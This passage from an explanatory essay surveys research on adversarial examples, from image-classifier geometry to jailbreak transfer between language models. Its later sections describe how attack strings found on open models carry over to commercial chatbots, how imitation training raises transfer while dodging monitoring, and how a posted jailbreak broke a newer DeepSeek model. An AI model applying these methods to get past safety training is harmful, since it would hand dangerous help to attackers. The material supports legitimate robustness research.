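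So the theorem doesn't show that guardrails can succeed. A table with the correct verdict for every representation could exist, like the perfect filter of Amer and colleagues, but nothing guarantees that training will find weights that give the same verdicts. Collisions in image classifiers don't show that text guardrails must fail either, because nobody has found a harmful prompt that the model can still act on but whose representation matches that of a harmless one. If the model can carry out the request, some trace of it must remain in the activations that produce the answer, and further training could in principle teach a detector to use that trace. A separate, smaller filter computes its own representations, which may not contain the trace.

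The image results apply more directly to models that accept pictures as well as text, as many now do. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) extended the search for matching representations to models that process images and text together. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to such models.

A text guardrail has to avoid the two failures found in image classifiers. An excessively sensitive guardrail can block a harmful request but allow a reworded version, while an excessively invariant one can miss a small edit that makes a harmless request harmful. Training a guardrail to ignore wording helps with the first failure but can cause the second, much as the digit classifier missed a 3 that had become a 5. A red team that only rewords known attacks tests only for excessive sensitivity. To find excessive invariance, it also has to start with requests that the guardrail rightly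 allows and edit them to make them harmful.

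## How much of the input space is adversarial

Adversarial inputs can be a tiny share of all inputs even when every ordinary input is very close to one. For example, if an image's 150,528 values are chosen at random from 0 to 255, the probability that none of them is 0 or 255 is (254/256)^150,528, or less than one in 10^512. There are still about 10^361,995 such images, and any other image can be turned into one by changing each 0 to 1 and each 255 to 254, a single brightness step. If a classifier got exactly these images wrong, tests on random images would find no errors, but an attacker could cause one every time with an invisible change.

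This is possible because an image has many values. An image with a single value has the property 99% of the time. Each added value is another chance to fail, so the share of images with the property shrinks towards zero, but the distance is still one step per value. No real network has this exact set of errors. Researchers study how close real networks' errors are to ordinary inputs, and why.

### Many small changes in one direction

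Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain adversarial examples. Suppose such a sum has 150,528 inputs and weights of average size 0.01, and every input changes by 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04.

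Suppose a shift of 1 is enough to change the label. Choosing the signs by coin toss would produce such a shift about once in 10^146 tries. But there are 2^150,528 ways to choose the signs, so about 10^45,167 of them work, and an attacker who knows the weights can get a shift of 15 at once. The attacker's shift is √150,528, or 388, times as large as a typical random one, and smaller weights wouldn't change this ratio because they would reduce both shifts by the same factor. For a small photograph with 3,072 values, the ratio is 55.

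This also explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes as large as the attacker's, and the networks still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong. Training on attacks made for the network reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

But a network is more complicated than a single sum. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the linear explanation doesn't easily explain why multi-step attacks succeed. If the network were linear, the best direction would never change, and an attacker would gain nothing by recalculating it after each step.

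### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether geometry could cause every kind of classifier to make errors close to ordinary inputs. They trained a network on an artificial task, telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

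They proved that no classifier can avoid this if it misclassifies even a small part of the sphere. If μ is the share it gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability q. For μ = 1% and n = 500, the distance is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in 10 million it is about 0.23. Making 100,000 times fewer errors therefore little more than doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

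Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. In 500 dimensions, 95% of a unit sphere's surface is within 0.09 of the equator. Errors are as far as possible from all other points when they form a cap around the pole. But so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap covering 1% of it must extend to within about 0.10 of the equator, which brings the errors close to almost every other point.

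The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable, because it doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors on the sphere. A simpler network in the same study learned the task perfectly when it had unlimited training data. When it had only a million training points, 325 of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong. These faults almost always cancelled out, so its estimated error rate was about 10^-20, but an attacker could still exploit them.

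### Whether photographs behave like spheres

Real photographs don't spread evenly over a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which together fill a cube. It covers any class of images whose probability density has a maximum, U. If all images were equally likely, U would be 1, and it rises as the class crowds into a smaller part of the cube. Suppose the classifier gives the class's label to no more than half of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

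1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. Spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 changes each value by less than one brightness step. A second theorem covers attacks that change a few values by any amount. For U = 1, changing 1,000 of the 150,528 values is enough to attack at least 99.7% of images.

The weak point of the first theorem is U, which can be enormous for real images. Suppose that photographs of cats used only half the range of each value and were otherwise random. U would then be 2^150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129, which is equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full brightness range. Anyone would notice such a change. U must be far larger for real photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are so alike. The theorem therefore can't show that real photographs are vulnerable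 to small changes, though they may still be.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels isn't enough to make classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. Classifiers for the larger digits were more vulnerable after ordinary training, but because of the training rather than the number of pixels. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, and call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

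Gilmer and colleagues found evidence against applying their own theorem to real data. They constructed a set that contained 1% of handwritten digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the other digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry required.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used CIFAR-10 to estimate how many of a network's failures under attack could be due to the geometry of the data. They used the usual limit on attacks, which lets each value change by up to eight brightness steps. They drew boxes around dense clusters of photographs and counted everything outside the boxes as an error, trying to leave as few photographs as possible within that limit of an error. One such set of errors contained 14% of the photographs and had 29%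 within the limit. A leading adversarially trained network of the time got 13% of unaltered photographs wrong and 53% wrong under attack, so geometry could account for little more than half of its failures under attack.

Networks have since closed much of this gap. The most robust one in Bunzel's comparison gets 6.4% of unaltered photographs wrong and about 25% under attack, while Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set of errors that contains 5.9% of the photographs and has 18% within reach of an attack. A better search could find a set with fewer photographs in reach, so 18% isn't a lower limit. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that later work raised the estimate of achievable robustness. Nobody knows whether training can reach that estimate, because it may be impossible to build a network that makes exactly those errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on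 the theory of deep learning, concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What a network accepts as a cat

While the geometric theorems concern the images a classifier receives, other research studies the images it accepts, including those no camera would produce.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dimension of the region of images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a given class. The method relies on the fact that two flat shapes generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. The method starts from a training image of a different class and searches the images reachable along d random directions for one that the network confidently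 assigns to the target class. The region's estimated dimension is 3,072, the dimension of the image space, minus the smallest d at which this search usually succeeds. It exceeded 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to find a "cat". Almost none of these images would look like cats to a person, because random changes to a picture of something else don't produce a recognizable cat.

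*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates how many such regions surround an image. Fort searched for a single change that could be added to many images at once and give each one a label he had chosen. If N regions with random labels surround each image and there are C labels, a given change gives all n images their chosen labels with probability (1/C)^n, so such a change should exist as long as N is at least C^n. With a ResNet-50 and 1,000 labels, the search succeeded on about 160 images at once, which would make N around 10^480. The estimate rests on a very simple model, and the changes were larger than the usual limit of eight brightness steps, so not all of the regions are within reach of an invisible attack. The estimate still suggests that there are too many regions for a defender to list.

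Salvatore and colleagues combined these ideas in March 2026. A network's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence (above 90% for CIFAR-10). To sample it, they started from random noise and changed the image step by step, keeping each value in its allowed range, until the network's confidence passed 90%. They collected up to a million samples and measured the samples' dimension by two methods.

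The first is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along independent directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others score 10. If one of the ten variances is nine times as large as each of the rest, the score falls to 18²/90, or 3.6, because half of the total variance is then in one direction.

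The other method uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^-d. This probability is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so d can be estimated from the typical ratio of the two distances. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. With too few, the method underestimates d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their results for networks as lower bounds.

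For comparison, they measured real photographs of each class, which stand for the human concept. The participation ratios were:

| Network | Values per image | Images the network accepts | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
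| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The second method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption and has no fixed classes, so the researchers accepted any picture that scored at least 0.6 for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs score only about 0.3 for a vague caption. The accepted pictures looked like noise, and a caption of random letters produced a manifold of about the same dimension.

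Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling a shape's width in every direction multiplies its volume by about a million (2^20) in 20 dimensions and by about 10^921 in 3,060. They conclude that the network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it.

A region can have a high dimension and still fill very little of the space. For example, images with no pixel values of 0 or 255 can vary in all 150,528 dimensions, but they make up less than one in 10^512 of all possible images. A network also can't be 90% confident of two classes at once, so the regions where it is 90% confident of each of its ten classes don't overlap and take up, on average, at most a tenth of the space each.

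To connect dimension with distance, the researchers worked out a simple case in which the manifold is a filled ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and each missing direction adds that much. The second term is the distance left over when the image lies outside the ellipsoid in the directions it does occupy. With D = 3,072 and the radii they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

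This is a large drop, but the usual limit of eight steps per value allows a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid therefore explains why networks with high-dimensional manifolds are easier to fool, but not why changes too small to see can fool them.

### Robust networks are still far from human concepts

If the dimension of the manifold causes the vulnerability, robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from random noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but a similar ranking. Networks trained on ImageNet showed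 both patterns.

Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs, and most of the images they accepted still looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, however, samples from the horse, dog and deer classes were recognisable, and their participation ratios were only 140, 133 and 80. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, and none of its samples were recognisable. The directions in which the networks' samples varied most also had little in common with those of real photographs.

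The correlation between robustness and lower-dimensional manifolds doesn't show that either causes the other, because adversarial training could produce both independently. Testing whether lower dimension improves robustness would require lowering it some other way. The 90% confidence threshold may also have contributed to the result. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about real photographs, but robust ones only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore selects typical images for a standard network and unusually clear ones for a robust network, which could reduce the variety measured for the robust network.

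The comparison with people has a similar problem. A photograph of a cat is still recognisable after a slight change to any of its 3,072 values, so the set of all images that people would call a cat also extends in every direction. The comparison measured only photographs from that set, while the network's samples began as noise and kept much of its variety. The figures of 3,060 and 10 are therefore a poor measure of the gap. The gap remains, though, because the same procedure produced recognisable horses from one of the most robust networks, and no person would call the standard network's noise a cat.

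An earlier result seems to conflict with this. In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that class regions had a higher dimension in networks that were more accurate or coped better with damaged images. The two findings may be compatible. A network that still recognises a cat through blur or static has to accept more images as cats, while one that resists attacks has to reject noise that merely contains the right faint pattern. If so, lowering the dimension alone isn't a sensible training goal, because it also matters which images the network rejects.

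### Dictating a language model's output

An ImageNet classifier takes over a million bits of input and gives one of 1,000 possible answers, which is about ten bits of output. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, suspected that this imbalance makes attacks easy. He could test the idea on language models because he could make the output as long as he liked. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 50,304 contain about 1,560 bits.

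He left the prompt as it was and altered the activations that the model's first layer produced for some of its tokens. A search of 300 steps then tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. He recorded the length at which half of the attacks succeeded, and found that it followed

t_max = κ × f × a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the fraction of each token's activations that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different prompts that the same change must work on, each with its own target. The factor κ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate. Fort derived it from a count of bits:

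κ = d × p / (χ × log₂ V),

where d is the number of activations per token, p is the number of bits in each, V is the size of the vocabulary, and χ is the number of input bits the attacker needs to control for each bit of output.

The smallest model in the Pythia family has 512 activations of 16 bits per token, or 8,192 bits. By controlling one token's activations, Fort could dictate about 24 output tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, which gives a ratio χ of about 22. In a larger Pythia model, he could dictate about 120 output tokens the same way. In the smallest model, the attack was just as strong with 100 tokens of other text between it and the output, and with about 2,000 it could still dictate eight tokens.

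Fort's summary puts χ between 16 and 25 across models of very different sizes. That range fits the five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For three other models, the smallest of which has 33 million weights, χ was 27, 29 and 49. The linear growth with a is therefore better supported than a constant ratio between input and output bits.

Someone typing into a chatbot can't set its activations directly. When Fort replaced tokens in the prompt instead, he needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token in the smallest Pythia model, whereas controlling one token's activations had let him dictate 24 output tokens. Tokens gave more control per bit, at about 8 input bits for each output bit, but they are a weaker attack because each token carries so few bits. Fort concluded that splitting text into tokens is in some sense a powerful defence. However, his simple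 search chose tokens one at a time, so a better search might need fewer than eight.

### From noise to jailbreaks

Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to behave similarly to the image models they studied. They write that, for any next token, there are probably exponentially many gibberish prompts that make a model likely to produce it. They warn that making models behave well across all possible text may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

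The number of such prompts is a poor guide to the danger from jailbreaks. Most of the images in a network's "cat" region are noise that nobody has a reason to use. Similarly, a gibberish prompt that makes a model begin its answer with "Sure" is useless to an attacker unless the model then gives the help the attacker wants, so the prompt must convey the request in some form. The rest can be gibberish, as the automatically found strings that people attach to harmful requests show. The useful prompts are therefore a special part of the set, and neither the dimension of a manifold nor Fort's law measures how large that part is.

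Forcing a model to output an exact random sequence, as Fort did, is also harder than jailbreaking it, because a jailbreaker accepts any of a vast number of useful answers and lets the model write the details. But the models he tested had no safety training to overcome. Because of these two differences, a developer can't use the law to work out how long a jailbreak has to be.

An attack's distance from a normal input matters less for jailbreaks than for altered photographs, because a jailbreaker can submit any prompt, however unlike ordinary text. It matters more for prompt injection, where the attacker may want to hide a small change in an otherwise normal document.

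Text also lacks the tiny adjustments that the linear explanation depends on, because replacing a token is always a jump. Long prompts could partly make up for this. Suppose an attacker can swap 200 words in a prompt for synonyms, and each swap moves the model's tendency to refuse up or down by 0.1. Choosing every word well would move it by 20, while choosing at random would typically move it by about 1.4. The ratio is again the square root of the number of choices. In a real model, the effects of different words interact, so they may not simply add up.

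One of the escapes Shafahi and colleagues describe is to let a classifier answer "I don't know". For text, a defender could do this with a filter that refuses any prompt that doesn't read like language. If ordinary writing leaves about eight plausible choices for each token, there are about 10^90,000 ordinary prompts of 100,000 tokens, out of 10^530,000 possible ones. The filter would block all but one in 10^440,000 prompts. That probably includes nearly every successful attack by number, but not a jailbreak that someone wrote in plain English.

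Image inputs remove much of the restriction that tokens place on attackers. A photograph of 150,528 values holds about 1.2 million bits, about the same as 68,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, and an attacker can adjust it in tiny steps. Fort warned in 2023 that models that insert images among the text as activations would be vulnerable in this way.

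## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Anyone who downloads a model can attack it for as long as they like, with full access to its weights and no company monitoring them. If the attack they find also works on a guarded commercial model, they barely need to test it there before the real attempt, so account bans and limits on tries do little to hinder them. But transfer could also help defenders, who would otherwise have to start again with each model. An attack that works on many models must exploit something they have in common, and a defender who found it could stop many attacks at once, as the argument from shared mechanisms assumes. People who want to repair models would also know where to look, because a weakness that separately trained models share probably comes from their data or their training method.

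### From one classifier to the next

Szegedy and colleagues noticed that attacks transfer between models in the same 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. They then altered test digits just enough to fool the first network every time. The altered digits fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors about 2.4% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the altered digits fooled the second network 98% of the time and the third 43% of the time. Random noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time.

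In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used transfer to attack classifiers whose internals they could not see. They sent 800 inputs to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a very simple model on its answers, and made adversarial examples for that model. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples. With the same method, a classifier hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%.

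The results varied more across different kinds of classifier on handwritten digits. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified between 47% and 89% of the altered digits, depending on which classifier they had been altered to fool. A deep neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. A majority vote among five kinds of classifier gave limited protection, since it still misclassified up to 44% of the digits altered to fool a single member.

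In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many separate directions of attack two networks share. Suppose one direction raises a network's loss the most, and a change with 15% of that effect is still enough to fool it. To a first approximation, a change's share of the greatest effect depends only on how far it points along that best direction. For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these shares add up to at most 1, so at most 1/0.15², or 44, directions can each reach 15%. For two simple networks trained on digits, the researchers found an average of 44 such directions that fooled the first network, and about 25 of them also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the second network 89% of the time.

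Between two convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, although random mixtures of the directions still worked 63% of the time. Each digit image has 784 pixels, so even 25 shared directions are a small part of the 784-dimensional space.

The networks' decision boundaries, where the label changes, also lay close together. In the direction of attack, the average digit was 1.64 from the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further. This is why slightly enlarging the changes helped so much in 2013, because a change that barely crosses one boundary can stop just short of the next. Adversarial training, in the form used at the time, widened the gap between the boundaries only to 0.63. The researchers' attacks moved each digit by 5, far enough to cross both boundaries, but this is a large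 change, equivalent to shifting every pixel by 18% of the brightness range.

Tramèr and colleagues also modified a set of digits so that attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a slightly more complex one, though both were accurate and easy to fool directly. Two models can therefore be easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks.

If the attacks that transfer lie in only a few directions, a defender can train on a few of them and expect to stop the rest. *PubDef* (2023), a defence against attacks developed on public models, relies partly on this reasoning. An analysis of 264 attacks on each of three photographs found some evidence for it, but mainly among attacks made on networks that already had robust training.

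### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks have similar boundaries because they learn the same real but fragile patterns from their data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For a task with two classes, where the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it stays useful on average after an attacker makes the worst possible change to each image within a fixed budget. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might be a reliable sign of a cat, but an attacker could reverse it by changing each pixel by a few steps.

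Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it doesn't discourage the use of such patterns. To test whether these patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a wrong label, and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then put the altered photograph in a new training set under the wrong label. To a person, the new set looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set from scratch and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

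| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, wrong label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the version in the bottom row, every dog might have the label "cat", so a network that learned from what people see would call normal dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network could get 43.7% right only by learning from the tiny changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because the changes may have added faint traces of features that people can see.

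To test this account, the researchers trained five network designs on altered photographs made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these photographs. This result fits the idea that attacks transfer between networks that pick up the same fragile patterns, though five designs are a small sample.

If the weakness comes from the data, changing the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by making a training set that contained mostly the features used by an adversarially trained network. They made each image by representation inversion, starting from an unrelated picture. New networks, including ones of other designs, became considerably more robust through ordinary training on these images. Defenders hope for fixes like this that work across networks, but this one removes information that helps with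 normal photographs, which may partly explain why robust classifiers are less accurate.

Non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that did not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't directly use such features "adversarial bugs". A defender who removed every shared pattern would still face these bugs, which may differ from one network to the next.

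### Strings that worked on commercial chatbots

In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that jailbreaks can also transfer between models. The researchers used an automated search to find attack strings on small open models, then tried the strings on commercial models, whose weights they did not have. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Claude. The researchers suggested that the rates might differ because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

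Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the strings on 13 open models. They counted a success only if a separate model classified the answer as harmful, whereas the earlier study had looked for certain phrases. They also subtracted the harmful answers that a model gave without the string. The strings worked on some models but had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Strings made for either the 7-billion-weight or the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 didn't work on the other. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

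The resistant models had all learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate good answers refused plain requests but were much easier to break with the strings. Much of the failure to transfer also came from the search not finding strong attacks. Strings made for the larger Llama 2 raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search can't reliably find a transferable string for these models, not that none exists. The journal version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

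### Shared inputs and private representations

In two 2024 studies, altered images that jailbroke one vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, almost never worked on another. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) that attacks on the data that models share can transfer, but attacks on a model's own representations usually can't, because each model arranges its representations differently.

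Suppose two networks each have two activations and always give the same answers, but the first network reads its answer from its first activation and the second network from its second. Changing the input photograph affects both answers equally, but adding 1 to the first activation in each network changes only the first network's answer.

The general version has H activations. The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its answer as w · φ(x), which means multiplying each activation by a weight in the list w and adding up the results. The second network stores the same representation rotated, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation or reflection. Its weights are Qᵀw, which undoes the rotation:

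(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks agree on every input, so any change to the input does exactly the same damage to both. Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the activations. The first answer moves by w · δ and the second by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). If δ may have a length of at most ε, the change that does the most damage to the first network points along its weights, so δ = εw/‖w‖. The damage to the second network, as a share of the damage to the first, is then

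R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

If Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the arrow's H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average is zero, and half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Ignoring the sign, the average size of R is about

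√(2 / (πH)),

or 0.012 for H = 4,096, a common number of activations in a language model. On average, the attack keeps little more than 1% of its force. The chance that it keeps at least a tenth is no more than 2 × exp(−4,095 × 0.1²/2), about one in 400 million.

Gupta and colleagues' formula implies that quadrupling the number of activations only halves the damage. They describe this fall as exponential, but it is slower than that. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially with the number of activations.

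Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as the researchers acknowledge, and don't produce the same output for every input. The derivation therefore gives a good reason to expect attacks on representations to fail on another model, but it doesn't show that attacks on inputs will succeed.

### Testing the distinction

For image classifiers, the researchers trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They took 20 photographs of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another class. When they added the change to the photographs, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. When they added it to the activations at a later layer, it worked on the original network but rarely on the others. Searching against up to seven networks at once or allowing a larger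 change didn't help. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much.

The test on language models used eight models in three groups, and the models in each group had the same number of activations per token. The attack placed 80 artificial tokens before the request, each a list of activations that matches no real text. These tokens often jailbroke the model they were made for but mostly had no effect on the others. This is the least certain of the results because the strength of the attacks varied a lot between runs.

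A follow-up experiment tested whether the arrangement of the representations was responsible. The researchers further trained a Llama model with about three billion weights on three datasets and kept 13 versions, including the original. Attacks on one version's activations now worked consistently on the others, often as well as on the version they were designed for. The versions' representations of the same text pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

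Some of those independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on a second measure, which compares how the two models arrange many texts relative to one another and ignores rotation. These models seem to organise text in much the same way but in differently oriented spaces, which is close to the situation in the derivation.

The last test used 16 vision-language models. Each combines a language model with an image encoder and a projector, a component that converts the encoder's output into activations the language model can use. The researchers made text jailbreaks for two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher when the models contained the same language model. The choice of image encoder made little difference. But in one of the 2024 studies, image jailbreaks barely worked on new models, even when the search for them used eight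 models at once.

According to Gupta and colleagues, an image acts like an attack on representations here because every projector translates it differently. When they skipped the projector and optimised the activations for the language model directly, the attacks transferred. This supports their explanation, but it also makes the distinction between attacks on data and attacks on representations less clear. Pixels are shared data for both classifiers and vision-language models, so to predict whether an attack will transfer, one has to know how similarly the original and target models process the input, not just that the attack changes it. The paper also notes that other researchers have made images that transfer, for instance by changing what a picture means or by targeting one request instead of many.

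The result limits one danger of image inputs, because an attacker may need the weights of the target model or a closely related one to benefit from adjusting pixels. Companies that build products on the same open language model have less protection, since their models may still be closely related after further training.

### Similar models, similar jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict which jailbreaks will transfer. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each from 20 open models. They scored each answer on how harmful and useful its content was, and measured a jailbreak's strength as the average score of its ten answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful on another model if any of that model's ten answers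 scored at least half marks.

The similarity measure compares how two models represent the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it finds the 100 others whose representations are closest in each model, then calculates how far the two lists overlap. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change which prompts are closest to each other, so an attack designed for one model's activations can fail on another model even when the two are very similar by this measure.

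The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never weak for highly similar pairs, though it was also strong for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. But this result is about how jailbreaks rank on each model, not how many succeed. If half of the prompts work on one model and only the strongest ten work on another, the rankings can match perfectly even though almost none of the jailbreaks transfer.

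The researchers also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, including jailbreaks made specially for the imitator. The training used no answers to harmful requests, so a company that watches only for such requests would miss this kind of preparation.

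This is better evidence than a correlation, and it fits the suggestion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers helped attacks reach OpenAI's models. The measured similarity may still not be the cause, because imitation changes much else about a model. Similarity also levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a slightly different course.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in representations that models share, and that developers should therefore rely on classifiers outside the model. Their experiments support the first point better than the second, because they didn't test any external classifier, and one built from a similar language model might share the flaw.

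### How much deployed models have in common

A jailbreak written for one version of a model can also work on the next. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request that they made directly. They then tried an unmodified jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on 100% of requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the answers were nearly as capable as the model's normal ones.

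The two models come from the same developer, so this case is closer to that of the 13 versions of Llama than to transfer between unrelated models. The attacker also gained little from the transfer. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the borrowed jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort, but they developed a new one in about 45 minutes that succeeded 99.6% of the time. The result is stronger evidence that the developer left a public weakness open than that all language models share a flaw.

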